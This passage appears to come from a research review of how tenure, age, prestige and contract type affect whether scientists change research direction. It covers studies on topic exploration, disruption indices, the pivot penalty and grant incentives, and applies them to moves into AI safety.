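The whole distribution of citations shifted as it would if average quality fell. Ten years after tenure, the number of papers relative to the tenure year was highest for barely cited papers and lower for each more cited group, with home runs lowest. In Brogaard and colleagues' 2017 draft, which used 30 journals instead of 51, the number of papers between the 10th and 50th percentiles stayed roughly level, and only papers above the median became rarer.

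A rough calculation suggests that these figures leave room for only a small increase in risk. It assumes that the quality of papers follows a bell curve. Between the second and tenth years, the share of home runs fell from 20 to about 15 percent, and the share of bombs rose by almost 60 percent (35 percent more bombs among 15 percent fewer papers). If bombs were 5 to 10 percent of papers to begin with, a lower average and a spread at most about 5 percent wider would produce both changes. Citations are a noisy measure and the bell curve is an assumption, but a large increase in risk should have been more visible in the figures.

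The number of papers in the top 5 percent fell only slightly less after tenure than the number in the top 10 percent. The difference should have been clear if, as a defender of the risk explanation could argue, the benefits of risk-taking appear in the one paper in a hundred that changes a field. The sample is too small to say much about such rare papers, since the 980 economists produced only about 80 to 110 home runs a year before tenure, after adjustment for co-authors, and perhaps a tenth as many papers in the top 1 percent. The timing doesn't support the risk explanation much either. In Manso's model, people learn from early failures which methods to keep, so results should eventually recover, but home runs were still declining ten years after tenure.

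The paper's own conclusion that economists take less risk after tenure has a similar problem. Safer work should produce fewer bombs as well as fewer home runs, but bombs became more common. *Why do we tenure?*, the first draft from May 2016, attributed the decline to less effort, which fits the distribution better.

Average quality can fall for reasons other than less effort, however. Economists may lose touch with new methods or promote their papers less. They may also have moved to subjects they know less well, and researchers are usually cited less when they change field. A professor who is coasting can have the same citation record for years as one who is retraining, so telling them apart requires looking directly at what they work on.

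Extra committee work and teaching may also help explain the decline. Brogaard and colleagues reject this as a full explanation because busy people would drop their weakest projects first, which would raise the share of home runs. The political scientist Saideman (2016) doubted that assumption in a response to an early version of the study, asking why professors with more service would gamble less if tenure frees them to gamble. Political scientists may also spend more of their time on books after tenure, when they no longer face a six-year deadline, and a count of articles leaves books out.

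### Did economists branch out?

Brogaard and colleagues also tested directly whether economists changed direction. They recorded whether each of 16,280 papers had a co-author, journal or subject area that was new to the economist. They tested whether such papers became more common after tenure, controlling for the calendar year, the economist's years as a professor, and how many previous co-authors, journals or subject areas the economist had.

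The study found no clear evidence that economists branched out more after tenure. Compared with the same economist's earlier papers, those written after tenure were 0.9 percentage points more likely to be in a new area and 1.2 points more likely to be in a new journal, but both differences were well within the range of chance. The margin of error for new areas allows an increase of about 3 points at most. When economists were not compared with themselves, those with tenure branched out slightly less. The test accounts for years of experience, so it separates tenure from age better than the topic counts of Tripodi and colleagues do.

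But the test would miss most changes of direction. There are only 12 subject areas, each journal belongs to one, and 16 general-interest journals form an area of their own. An economist who moved from taxation to the economics of AI could publish in the same general-interest journals as before, and the test would not detect the change. Papers outside the 51 journals do not count, so an economist who took up epidemiology would appear to be publishing less.

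*Post Tenure Agenda*, a post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, shows how this could happen. Its author had just received tenure at Providence College after publishing 26 articles, and planned to learn a second specialty and write more books, policy papers and replications. Little of that would appear in leading economics journals, so if the plan succeeded, the data would show a decline. The author also thought it "surprisingly rare" for economists to change the kind of research they do after tenure. This is only an impression, but it agrees with the test.

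The two large studies are therefore compatible. Tripodi and colleagues count a professor as exploring if a single small cluster of papers is new, while the economists' test measures whether moves between whole branches of the discipline become more frequent. Professors could easily start many new clusters while seldom changing branches. Together, the results suggest that adding a nearby topic is common after tenure and moving to a distant one is uncommon, but they don't show how much of either is due to tenure.

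### Smaller studies

Franzoni and Rossi (2017), in *Academic tenure, risk-taking and the diversification of scientific research*, come closest to a separate test of the first result. They followed 562 scientists for 15 years and grouped the scientists' papers into themes by wording instead of references. They used the Blau index to measure how evenly each scientist's papers were spread across themes. The index is one minus the sum of the squared shares of each theme. A scientist with all ten papers on one theme scores 0, one with eight on one theme and two on another scores 0.32, and one with five on each scores 0.5.

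Tenure was associated with more diverse research, even after controlling for fixed differences between scientists. This result agrees with the topic counts, which is useful because the methods differ. But the index is better at detecting added themes than moves between themes, since a scientist who switched entirely from one theme to another would score 0 both before and after the move.

Gautheron (2023), in *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape*, studied 2,094 high-energy physicists between 2000 and 2019, a group close to the one that Tripodi and colleagues left out. Physicists in more stable institutional positions had more conservative research interests. That seems to contradict Franzoni and Rossi, but a stable affiliation is not the same as tenure, and people with conservative interests may find it easier to keep a stable position.

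Law professors published more after tenure without clearly exploring more new subjects. In *Academic Tenure*, Yoon (2016) followed US law professors who started between 1993 and 2002 through their first ten years. Those with tenure published more often, in journals of similar standing, and attracted about as many citations. Most of the increase disappeared once Yoon left out articles that journals had invited. Journals usually invite people because of what they are already known for, so many of the extra articles were probably on familiar subjects. Brogaard and colleagues describe Yoon's results as a rise until tenure and a slight fall afterwards. Both can be true, since output can fall from its peak and still be higher than in the early years.

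Brogaard and colleagues also mention two older studies, which measured productivity and offer little evidence about changes in research direction. Holley (1977) found that 97 sociologists published less after tenure, and that the quality of their work fell. Li and Ou-Yang (2010) found no significant change in the impact of economists and finance professors at 25 leading schools, which Brogaard and colleagues attribute to a smaller sample.

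### What these methods would miss in AI safety

None of these studies looked at AI safety. But if two-thirds of newly tenured professors take up a new topic within five years, a general reluctance to start anything new probably does not explain why most of them stayed out of AI safety. This holds even if tenure is not the reason they take up new topics. It applies only to adding safety as a further topic, because the studies did not measure how often professors move their whole research programme.

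They could not have caught many moves into AI safety in any case. The publication records of Tripodi and colleagues end by 2020 and those of Brogaard and colleagues by 2014, before the field became prominent. Running the same topic detection on newer data would not be enough either, because the method would sort different kinds of move in misleading ways:

| Hypothetical move by a tenured professor | Likely result of topic detection |
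|---|---|
| A vision researcher who studies how small changes fool image classifiers starts to present this work as safety research | A continued topic |
| A machine learning researcher writes several papers on testing language models for dangerous abilities | A new topic, as for anyone who takes up language models |
| A theorist writes one paper on alignment that cites nothing their other papers cite | No topic |
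| A roboticist winds down old projects over three years and takes new students only for safety | A new topic and a continued one, as for someone with a sideline |

Machine learning poses a further problem, because papers on very different questions often cite the same few works on network designs and training methods. A single shared reference is enough to link two papers, so a professor's safety papers could end up in the same cluster as their earlier work. A professor who published less while switching to safety could also fall below five papers and be left out of the analysis.

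The novelty measures would do no better. A safety paper that cites the usual machine learning conferences combines familiar sources, however new the subject is to its author. And the main measure uses only pairs of journals, although much of machine learning appears at conferences. (The check that adjusts for year and subfield includes them.)

Tripodi and colleagues also tried a measure that does not use references. They turned each paper's title and abstract into a list of 128 numbers that represents its wording, and calculated how far each paper was from the same author's papers of the previous five years. This would show that a machine learning professor had moved a long way, but not whether the move was into AI safety or medical imaging. To find that out, someone would have to classify the papers by subject and track the safety share of each professor's work year by year, from well before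 tenure until long enough after it to include a few years of retraining.

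## Comparisons that separate tenure from age, prestige and type of contract

Before-and-after studies cannot easily separate the effects of tenure from those of age and reputation, which increase over the same years. In other studies, one of these factors varies while the others stay roughly fixed, although few of those studies were designed to examine tenure.

| Comparison | What differs | What stays roughly the same | What can still mislead |
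|---|---|---|---|
| The same scientists early and late in their careers | Age and experience | Talent and temperament | Most long careers include a permanent post at some point |
| US and British scientists before and after the US ended mandatory retirement | How long US professors may stay | Worldwide trends in publishing | Anything else that changed in only one country |
| Winners of a major prize and close contenders | Prestige | Age, ability and job security | The prize committee's reasons for its choice |
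| Fixed-term and permanent researchers in the same years | Contract | Period and country | Who gets which contract |

### Novelty and disruption over a career

*Aging and the narrowing of scientific innovation* (Cui, Lin, Wu and Evans, 2026, *Science*) covers 12.5 million scientists who each published at least three papers between 1960 and 2020, with age counted from first publication. According to the summary in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026), the main result is that scientists get better with age at linking previously unconnected work (novelty) but become less likely to replace established ideas with new ones (*disruption*, in the study's terms).

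A paper counts as disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on. The usual index is

D = (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j + N_k)

where N_i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, N_j the number that cite both, and N_k the number that cite only the references. If 60 later papers cite a paper alone, 20 cite it along with its references and 120 cite only the references, D is 40/200, or 0.2. If all 80 papers that cite it also cited its references, D would be −0.4.

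Among 64,385 scientists with careers of 40 years or more, the chance of writing one of the 10 percent most disruptive papers fell sharply with career age in every field. According to Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's magazine, the average age of the papers a scientist cites also rises by about a month with each year of their career, and the paper they cite most often typically came out two years before their own first publication.

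The *Science* study found that novelty rises with age among scientists in general, many of whom never had an American tenure-track job. Ageing alone could therefore produce the small, gradual rise that Tripodi and colleagues observed after tenure, so the case that tenure causes it is weak.

Tenure may still have an effect beyond that of career age. The *Science* study measures years since first publication, not job security. Because scientists get permanent posts at very different ages, an average over millions of careers would hide a jump at tenure. The data of Tripodi and colleagues could show whether tenure matters, because ten years after the doctorate some of the professors they studied had tenure and others did not. If it does, novelty should have risen faster among those with tenure.

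An earlier version of the work, *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans, 2022), bears more directly on research direction. It tracked the subject keywords on the papers of 566,369 scientists and found that the share of topics a scientist repeated from one year to the next rose with career age and then levelled off. If security, which also tends to come with age, made scientists change topics more, one would expect that share to fall. Part of the rise may occur because someone who runs a large group publishes more papers a year and so has more chances to repeat a keyword. The rise is also compatible with the finding that two-thirds of newly tenured professors take up a new topic, because nearly all of them keep an old one.

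Studies of age have their own selection problem. Less successful researchers tend to leave, so the older scientists in any dataset are "the ones who have stood the test of time", as the economist Gerald Marschke puts it, quoted by SciTechDaily. Following only people with 40-year careers keeps the group the same throughout but excludes everyone who left.

### How far to trust the disruption index

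Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, object that the index measures citation habits and that nobody has shown these habits reveal when new ideas replace old ones. A paper can score 0.33 based on only three later papers, if two cite it but not its references and one cites both. Using the study's own data, they found that Iraq (57.5 percent) and Nigeria (56 percent) had the highest shares of papers scoring above zero, though Iraq is not regarded as the world leader in groundbreaking science. China's share was 26.9 percent, although its scientists were about as early in their careers.

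Differences between countries matter less when one person's early papers are compared with their later ones. But citation habits also change with age. If older scientists cite more of the classics that everyone in their field cites, N_j and N_k will rise and D will fall, regardless of what their papers contain. The fall in disruption may therefore be partly the same finding as the shift to older references. The rise in novelty does not depend on D, so it still supports the argument about tenure, though novelty scores are also calculated from reference lists.

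Evidence from the wording of papers avoids the problem and supports the same conclusion about age. Nature News' *Young scientists lead the way on fresh ideas* (2015) reported an analysis of more than 20 million biomedical papers, in which younger researchers were much more likely to work on innovative topics. Senior researchers were more likely to publish in hot areas when they were supervising a younger scientist, which supports the suspicion that students bring in some of the new topics that appear after tenure.

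### Scientists who keep changing field

Averages over age also hide large differences between people. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, a preprint that shares two authors with the *Science* study, measured how quickly scientists enter new fields as they publish. They fitted the relation

F ~ N^β

where N is the number of papers so far and F the number of different fields those papers cover. Herbert Simon, who worked in economics, psychology, computer science and philosophy, has a β of 0.72. The physicist Giovanni Abbiendi has 0.23. Each time the number of papers doubles, the number of fields grows by about 65 percent for Simon and 17 percent for Abbiendi. Unlike a simple count of fields, β does not automatically go up with the length of a career.

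Lin and colleagues then divided 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years into quarters by β. The chance of a paper being among the 5 percent most disruptive fell with career age in all four. But it was higher throughout for the quarter with the highest β (generalists) than for the quarter with the lowest (specialists), and about the same for generalists late in their careers as for specialists early in theirs. Lin and colleagues write in the abstract that generalists "sustain" innovation while specialists decline, which slightly overstates the difference, since the generalists declined too.

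The comparison is also partly circular as a guide to what would happen if a specialist started to explore, because β covers the whole career. A scientist who did well in a new field at 55, and stayed productive because of it, is counted as a generalist all along. The preprint does show that some people are persistently more willing to change field than others, and that students tend to resemble their supervisors in this.

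Generalists published substantially fewer papers a year at every stage, so a committee that counts papers after six years will tend to deny them tenure. The people most inclined to use job security to change direction may therefore be less likely to get it. If so, comparing tenured professors with everyone else would understate the effect of job security on willingness to change direction. Lin and colleagues did not look at tenure decisions, so this is a guess, but data on who was denied tenure could test it.

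### The end of mandatory retirement

American universities could once make professors retire at a fixed age. *Why Has Science Become an Old Man’s Game?* (Fons-Rosen, Gaulé and Hrendash, 2023) describes how Congress first exempted professors from its ban on age discrimination, then raised their compulsory retirement age to 70 in 1982 and abolished it from January 1994. Steimer, Larrègue and Gingras attribute the change to the Supreme Court instead. Since then, tenure in the United States has lasted for life, which Fons-Rosen and colleagues call unique among developed countries.

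The *Science* study used this as a natural experiment. It compared the age of references in American and British papers from 1989 to 1999, and concluded that the reform "caused" American scientists to cite older literature. The evidence is thin. Larrègue and Gingras point out that the difference is statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, when it is about 0.3 years. They extended the series in both directions and found that references had been getting older in both countries long before 1994, with no visible break. They also found that the small gap between the two countries began to open around 1989.

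Their other argument is less convincing. They note that the two national series have a correlation of 0.97, but two series that both rise steadily will correlate strongly even if a gap of a few months opens between them.

The size of the effect is a bigger problem for the original claim. If references age by a month for each year of a career, then for references to shift by 0.3 years, the average age of American authors would have to rise by more than three and a half years relative to that of British authors within five years. Fons-Rosen and colleagues found that the average age of US chemistry faculty rose from 39 to 53 between 1960 and 2010, or 1.4 years every five years. Slower hiring accounts for about half of that rise, and slower hiring and later retirement together account for close to 80 percent. The reform also changed less than it might have, because some universities had never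 had a compulsory retirement age and others made exceptions. Only half of those employed at 65 were still there at 69, both before and after the reform. For the reform to have produced the whole shift, the professors who stayed on would have had to change what other researchers cite.

Reviewers may have a small effect on the age of the literature that authors cite. Cui and co-authors compared preprints with the published versions and found signs that older reviewers steer authors towards older literature. If so, seniority affects other people's research, and job security prolongs that effect.

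In the worked example, a new line is worth trying only if enough secure years remain. Abolishing mandatory retirement at 70 gave a 62-year-old in 1993 more of those years, so the reform could also be used to test whether having too few held older professors back. If it did, professors in their early sixties should have started more new topics after 1994 than professors of the same age did before, and more than their British counterparts. National averages of reference age cannot show whether they did.

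### Prestige without extra security

Studies of prizes come closer to isolating prestige, which usually accompanies tenure. In *Prizes and Productivity*, Borjas and Doran (2015) compared winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous award in mathematics, with similarly brilliant contenders who did not win. The two groups published at about the same rate until the year of the award. Afterwards the winners published less than the contenders and worked more on subjects unfamiliar to them. Borjas and Doran attribute roughly half of the fall in output to this experimenting, since learning a new subject takes time from writing papers.

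Nearly everyone in both groups would have had a permanent post or could easily have got one, so job security explains little of the difference. The prize money also explains little, since it is only about 15,000 Canadian dollars. The medal mainly adds standing, which a medallist keeps even after spending three years on a subject and getting nowhere.

Contenders past the medal's age limit of 40 had stopped competing for it, just as the winners had, so the end of that competition alone would not explain the difference between the two groups. But the contenders could still aim for other prizes, which may have kept them closer to the work they were known for. Whether or not competition explains the difference, the obstacle that the prize removed was about reputation, as in the model by Prendergast and Stole, where senior people avoid changes that might make them look wrong.

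Nobel laureates show a similar pattern, though the comparison is weaker. Tripodi and colleagues cite work showing that laureates, too, often turn to less familiar topics. *Scientific elite revisited* (Jichao Li, Yin, Fortunato and Wang, 2020) traced nearly all science laureates of the past century and found that the impact of their papers dipped after the prize and then recovered. Learning a new topic would produce a temporary dip, but so would a couple of years of travel and speeches. Most laureates had held secure jobs for decades by then, so tenure either had not been enough to make them change topics or had already prompted any changes it was going to.

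Success does not always make scientists freer to change direction. In the 2022 data of Cui and colleagues, the references of scientists whose most cited paper came in their first five years aged faster than those of scientists whose most cited paper came after twenty years. James Evans, a co-author of both versions, compares famous scholars to ageing musicians whose fans want the old hits. This seems to contradict the prize studies, but the measure favours the result, because anyone with an early hit has an old paper worth citing, along with the literature around it. The Fields comparison is better designed because it compares winners with people who were nearly as successful. However, it covers only a few dozen mathematicians, who need no laboratory and can work with few grants. A prize would do less to help a chemist change direction if their equipment suits only one kind of experiment.

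### Fixed-term and permanent contracts

The most direct test would give similar researchers different contracts and record what they work on. A reform in Italy unintentionally came close to this. Until 2010, Italian assistant professors had permanent posts, with tenure almost guaranteed after three years. The reform replaced these posts with fixed-term contracts, one type of which could lead to a permanent associate professorship, and set minimum publication standards for promotion. Universities phased in the change, and by 2016 all new assistant professors were on the new contracts.

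Nieddu, Nisticò and Pandolfi (2025), in *The Effects of Tenure-Track Systems on Selection and Productivity in Economics*, compared economics graduates with graduates in fields such as medicine and veterinary science, where fewer people went into academia and the reform mattered less. Before the reform, 32 percent of new economics PhDs became professors in Italy within five years. The reform cut this share by nearly 17 percentage points, while the share who went into academia abroad roughly doubled from about 4 percent. Stronger graduates, judged by whether they had held funding for their doctorate, were especially likely to leave. Job security had been the main attraction of Italian academia because pay was low, and pay did not rise enough to make up for the lost security.

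For about two years, Italian universities hired researchers on both permanent contracts and new, less secure ones. Those on the new contracts published about as many papers as those with permanent posts, and more in highly ranked journals. Insecurity may have pushed them to aim higher, but so could the new promotion standards, and universities may have offered the two contracts to different people. Publication counts and journal rankings also don't measure what the papers were about. The firmest conclusion from Italy is that removing security changed who became a professor before it could change what any professor chose to study.

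Japanese data show a similar difference. *Fixed-Term Contracts and the Composition of Academic Research Output* (Inoue, Matsumoto and Tanaka, 2026) linked a 2020 survey of university researchers to their publications and adjusted for earlier performance. Fixed-term researchers published about as many papers as permanent ones, but in better journals and with more citations. They also reported putting more of their effort into research, and adjusting for this narrowed the gap. These results fit the simple moral-hazard explanation better than the idea that security produces better work. But fixed-term researchers are usually younger, and adjusting for past performance does not remove every difference that goes with age.

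Neither study measured topics or novelty, but some researchers have described how contracts affect their choice of topic. In a survey of about 350 geographers in Britain, some said that temporary contracts pushed them towards safe or fashionable subjects, and one felt pressure to work on "buzz worthy" issues (Science|Business, *Survey of UK researchers finds that precarious employment leads to conservative science*). James Esson, a professor of geography who worked on the survey report, told Times Higher Education that people choose "safer, but more palatable" research in the hope of getting a job (*Use of fixed-term posts ‘stifling more critical research’*).

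The survey respondents' explanation, that their contracts shaped their choices, fits the Japanese result well. Fashionable topics in good journals attract citations, so researchers in insecure jobs could be cited more because they take fewer risks. But the respondents had reason to complain and may be wrong about the cause.

Choosing a safe topic is also different from choosing a fashionable one. A temporary researcher might avoid a small, unproven subject, then hurry into it once it has money and jobs. None of these studies covered AI safety, but the same pattern there would mean that job insecurity discouraged people from entering the field when it was tiny and encourages them now. Permanent staff would feel both pressures less.

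Changes in US employment law allow a cleaner comparison within companies. From the 1970s, state courts began at different times to recognise exceptions to the rule that employers can fire people at will. *The Paradox of Inventors’ Job Security* uses these changes to study corporate inventors. It argues that job security encourages inventors to invest in knowledge that is useful to their current employer, so their inventions draw more on the firm's own technology and become less novel. Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian (2014), in *Wrongful Discharge Laws and Innovation*, had used the same legal changes and concluded that protection against unfair dismissal led to more innovation. Both can be right if secure inventors produce more inventions but less novel ones.

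The argument about firm-specific knowledge applies only partly to universities because, as Masten points out, professors can take most of their expertise elsewhere. A laboratory built around one instrument is more like a company in this respect.

### New state laws on tenure

Several American states have recently changed the terms of tenure for professors who already have it. Those changes could eventually allow the comparison that these studies lack.

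Texas passed Senate Bill 18 in 2023. An early version would have ended tenure for new hires, but the final law keeps it and defines it as a right to continue in a post unless the university dismisses the professor for good cause. The causes it lists include professional incompetence, repeated failure to perform duties, and failure to complete a development programme after a poor review. Tenured professors face a performance evaluation at least once every six years.

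Ohio's Senate Bill 1, in force since June 2025, sets a shorter cycle, with faculty evaluations every year. A tenured professor who falls short in the same category in two of the past three years faces a post-tenure review, which can lead to dismissal. In February 2026, Oklahoma Governor Kevin Stitt signed an executive order requiring regional universities and community colleges to stop granting new tenure and use renewable contracts. The state's research universities may keep tenure, with regular reviews.

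The Ohio rule matters most for a change of direction. Someone who moves their main research programme may publish little for two or three years, about as long as the law allows before a review. A department that approves of the move can adjust its expectations, so the rule's effect depends largely on how universities apply it. The Oklahoma order affects research less because it covers regional universities and community colleges, which mostly teach.

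No published study appears to have measured how these laws affect research direction. It is still early, since a project that a Texas professor started after the law took effect in September 2023 may only now be reaching print. A good study would compare professors who already had tenure in Texas or Ohio with similar professors in states that did not change their tenure rules, and would track their topics from several years before the change. It would also have to follow those who left the state. If the professors with the best outside offers leave first, as the strongest graduates did in Italy, the average research programme in Texas could change even if no individual professor changes direction.

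## Measurements of what a change of field costs

A secure professor's willingness to try a new line of research should depend on how much worse their first work in it will be. The worked example of the known and new lines used an assumed figure for this drop in quality. Citation records of papers that scientists wrote outside their usual area give a better idea of its size, as does the amount of grant money it takes to draw scientists to an unfamiliar topic.

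### The size of a move

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, call any departure from a researcher's earlier work a pivot and give it a size from 0 to 1. They count how often a new paper cites each journal or conference, do the same for everything its author published in the previous three years, and compare the two lists:

pivot size = 1 − (R_new · R_past) / (|R_new| × |R_past|)

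R_new and R_past are the two lists of counts, treated as vectors. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. It equals 1 if the new paper cites the same venues in the same proportions as before, and 0 if it cites none of those venues.

Suppose a professor's recent papers cite venues A, B and C in shares of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and a new paper cites them in shares of 0.3, 0 and 0.7. Only A is cited in both, so the numerator is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The vectors have lengths of about 0.72 and 0.76, which gives a pivot size of 1 − 0.18 / (0.72 × 0.76), or about 0.67. A new paper with shares of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 would have a pivot size below 0.01.

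A score of 0.67 is only slightly above that of the median paper in 2020, which was 0.60 excluding research on COVID-19. Hill and colleagues give three examples of researchers who published on COVID-19 that year. One who had studied a related coronavirus in camels scored 0.18, one who had worked on HIV and influenza vaccines scored 0.51, and one who had modelled urban crime scored 0.95. The last score may overstate how much the crime modeller had to learn, since one of their earlier papers was about how viruses spread through networks. The scores measure the distance between two literatures, and methods can carry over from one to the other.

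Hill and colleagues did not look at AI safety, but the example can be applied to moves into it. If A and B are two big machine learning conferences and C is a venue for alignment research, a machine learning professor's first safety paper could easily have the second set of shares, because it would cite the same conferences for its models and training methods. The measured distance would be almost zero, even though the purpose of the research had changed. A physicist who had cited little machine learning would score much higher, and a philosopher who had cited none could score 1.

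Publication databases treat each year's conference proceedings as a new journal, which makes computer scientists' pivot sizes too high. If a professor's past papers cite the 2017, 2018 and 2019 editions of one conference equally, and a new paper does the same with the 2018, 2019 and 2020 editions, the pivot size is 0.33 even though the subject has not changed. Comparing computer scientists' scores with physicists' scores is therefore risky.

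### Fewer hit papers

Hill and colleagues applied the measure to 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4 percent were hits (again the top 5 percent for their field and year), compared with 2.2 percent of those with the largest pivots. This decline, which they call the pivot penalty, appeared in more than nine out of ten fields and has grown steeper over five decades.

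Rare successes did not make up for this, because papers with small pivots were three to seven times as likely as papers with large ones to reach the top 10 percent by citations, the top 0.1 percent and several levels in between. Large pivots are also harder to publish. Almost all the preprints with the smallest pivots were published within five years, but only two-thirds of those with the largest were. Counting the unpublished third as failures would lower the 2.2 percent to about 1.5 percent.

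Small and large pivots differ in hit rate partly because different researchers write them. An earlier draft, *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (2024), compares each researcher's papers with one another. The smallest pivots were 2.1 percentage points more likely to be hits than the same researcher's other papers, and the largest were 1.8 points less likely. This 3.9-point gap is about three-quarters of the gap found when all papers are compared.

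Readers in a new field may also ignore even good work by someone they don't know. To test this, Hill and colleagues compared papers that the same author had published in the same journal, and the penalty was about a quarter smaller. An unfamiliar audience therefore seems to explain some of the penalty, but missing expertise probably explains more. Papers with large pivots tend to combine sources in ways that are unusual for science as a whole, but they have little of the conventional grounding that highly cited papers usually have. The penalty also appears in patents, where 8.0 percent of the smallest pivots and 3.8 percent of the largest were hits. Many inventors work for companies that offer nothing like tenure, so the penalty is not limited to university careers.

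An important weakness of the measure is that it counts every paper with a researcher's name on it, so a statistician who helps with one medical trial and then returns to statistics is recorded as making a large pivot. Many large pivots must be favours or side projects of this kind, which tell us little about professors who move their main research programme.

Pivot size also shrinks quickly for anyone who stays in the new field. In the example above, the professor's first paper scores 0.67. Once papers of the new kind account for half of the last three years' citations, the next such paper scores 0.17. After three years of only such papers, the next one scores 0. The measured penalty therefore applies to the first few papers after a move. Hill and colleagues leave open whether someone who starts poorly should give up or persist, the question a professor with 25 secure years ahead would most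 want answered.

### Researchers pushed out of a subject

Some researchers may choose to change fields because they have run out of ideas, which would lower their citations wherever they went. Hill and colleagues therefore looked for researchers whom outside events had pushed to move. They followed 164,988 researchers who had cited one of 13,455 papers before its retraction but had not written it. The comparison group had cited other papers from the same journal and year, and had published at a similar rate.

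After the retraction, the affected researchers' average pivot size rose by 0.025 relative to the comparison group, and their hit rate fell by 0.4 percentage points. Among the 18,505 who had cited the retracted paper more than once, and so presumably relied on it more, pivot size rose by 0.037 and the hit rate fell by 0.7 points.

The fall in hits looks too large for a shift of only 0.037. Among papers from 2010, a researcher's hit rate was about 5 points lower for a pivot of 1 than for a pivot of 0. At that rate, a shift of 0.037 should lower the hit rate by about 0.2 points. Forced moves may turn out worse than chosen ones. But a retraction can also discredit a whole subject, and then even researchers who stay in it will attract fewer citations. Hill and colleagues think any such bias works against their finding, because a retraction would also lower citations to the researchers' earlier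 papers.

Their second test, of 843 psychologists who had repeatedly cited studies that later failed to replicate, gives more reason for doubt. The psychologists' pivot size rose by only 0.014, but their hit rate fell by 1.5 points. If pivoting caused all of that fall, a full pivot would lower the chance of a hit by 112 percentage points, which is impossible. The estimate is very imprecise, but it suggests that bad news about a subject hurts its researchers in other ways too. The two tests make it more credible that moving lowers impact, but they don't show by how much.

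### Researchers pulled towards an urgent subject

COVID-19 attracted researchers to a new topic rather than forcing them out of an old one. By May 2020, 4.5 percent of all new scientific papers were about it. The median pivot size of these papers was 0.82, so most were far from their authors' earlier work. They were too recent for citation counts, so Hill and colleagues rated each one by how often its journal had published hits.

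COVID-19 papers appeared in better journals than other papers with the same pivot size. But their pivots tended to be large, and the penalty for large pivots cancelled most of this advantage. The 45 percent of COVID-19 papers with the largest pivots appeared, on average, in weaker journals than non-COVID papers with pivots of median size or smaller.

The penalty was less uniform across fields for COVID-19 papers, though. Hill and colleagues found that larger pivots went with weaker journals in about 60 percent of fields for these papers, compared with about 90 percent for papers on other subjects that year. When demand for a subject is high enough, newcomers in many fields seem to do nearly as well as people who already worked close to it.

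In 82 percent of fields, scientists who published on COVID-19 were further into their careers, on average, than those who did not, and in 83 percent their earlier work had more impact. This may be partly because senior scientists put their names on more papers and so have more chances to appear on one about COVID-19. Most of them probably added COVID-19 to their existing topics. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the view that senior researchers are too inflexible to respond to an emergency.

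AI safety could give newcomers an advantage similar to the one COVID-19 research gave them if enough journals, conferences and funders want work on it. The advantage would be smaller, however, because researchers still dispute the importance of AI safety, whereas almost everyone agreed within weeks that COVID-19 was urgent.

### Whether senior researchers pay more

Hill and colleagues found that the penalty is slightly steeper for researchers further into their careers. They call the effect small, since each extra year makes the penalty only 1.6 percent steeper. Over a whole career that adds up, as their regression on papers from 2010 shows:

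| Years since first publication | Chance of a hit with no pivot | Chance of a hit with a full pivot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.7% | 3.7% | 7.0 points |
| 25 | 12.8% | 3.7% | 9.1 points |

On these figures, experienced researchers do no worse than beginners when they move to an entirely new field. They have more to lose by moving because they do better in their own field, like the specialist in the worked example, whose known line of research succeeded more often.

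Even this may result from selection, since less successful researchers tend to leave. When Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same researcher, and included only researchers with the same recent output, the pattern reversed. A full pivot lowered the chance of a hit by 5.0 points in the first three years of a career, 3.7 points in years four to nine, and 3.1 points after that. The differences between these figures could be due to chance, so there is no good evidence that the same move reduces a senior researcher's citations more than a junior researcher's.

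### Criticisms of the pivot study

The Unjournal, an organisation that publishes evaluations of research papers, obtained an evaluation of the earlier draft. Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that the evaluator praised the data and the breadth of the result, but thought Hill and colleagues had said too little about the benefits of pivoting and could have measured distance by fields instead of journals. The evaluator also thought that the timing of rewards, or changes in what journals prefer, might explain the pattern.

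Hill and colleagues do not seem to have replied. RePEc, an index of economics papers, lists authors' responses to several other evaluations in the series but none to this one. Hill and colleagues' own checks address the last concern fairly well, since the penalty also appears when they sort the cited papers into 154 fields. It appears whether they count citations over two, five or ten years, so slow recognition of individual papers cannot fully explain it.

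None of those checks covers benefits that come through later papers. A professor's first three papers in a new field might get little attention but teach them enough to write a very good fourth. By then the pivot size would be low, so the fourth paper's success would count as evidence for staying close to one's earlier work. This is the study's most serious gap as a guide to whether people should change direction.

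Academica's *We must address the "pivot penalty" that affects researchers exploring new fields* reports that a *Nature* editorial about the study argued that science should encourage and reward moves into new fields. Hill and colleagues are more inclined to recommend hiring people who already have the expertise, and supporting a wide range of specialists before anyone knows which of them the world will need. The editorial has the better case if later papers make up for the early losses.

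### The price of redirecting a scientist

Citation records cover only people who changed field and published. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied an earlier stage, when scientists decide whether to apply for money to work on something different. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets most applicants propose their own topics, but it sometimes sets money aside and calls for applications on topics it chooses. Myers used text-matching software to score how similar each call was to each scientist's past papers, then modelled who applied, allowing for the competition that applicants would expect.

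According to a working paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), getting a scientist to move one standard deviation further from their past work took a fourfold increase in the grant money they could expect, or an extra $1 million a year.

One standard deviation is a small step. Myers gives the example of a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same species would be an unusually close next project, and testing a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV would be a typical one. Most outsiders would struggle to see how the two projects differ, yet it takes roughly the fourfold increase to make the second as attractive as the first. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), money had some influence on who applied, but closeness to past work had far more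 influence.

If each further step also multiplied the money needed by four, two steps would take 16 times as much and three would take 64 times. This extrapolation goes well beyond what the estimate can support, but it makes it unlikely that grants alone could persuade a physicist to move into AI safety. Researchers who make such a move presumably have other reasons.

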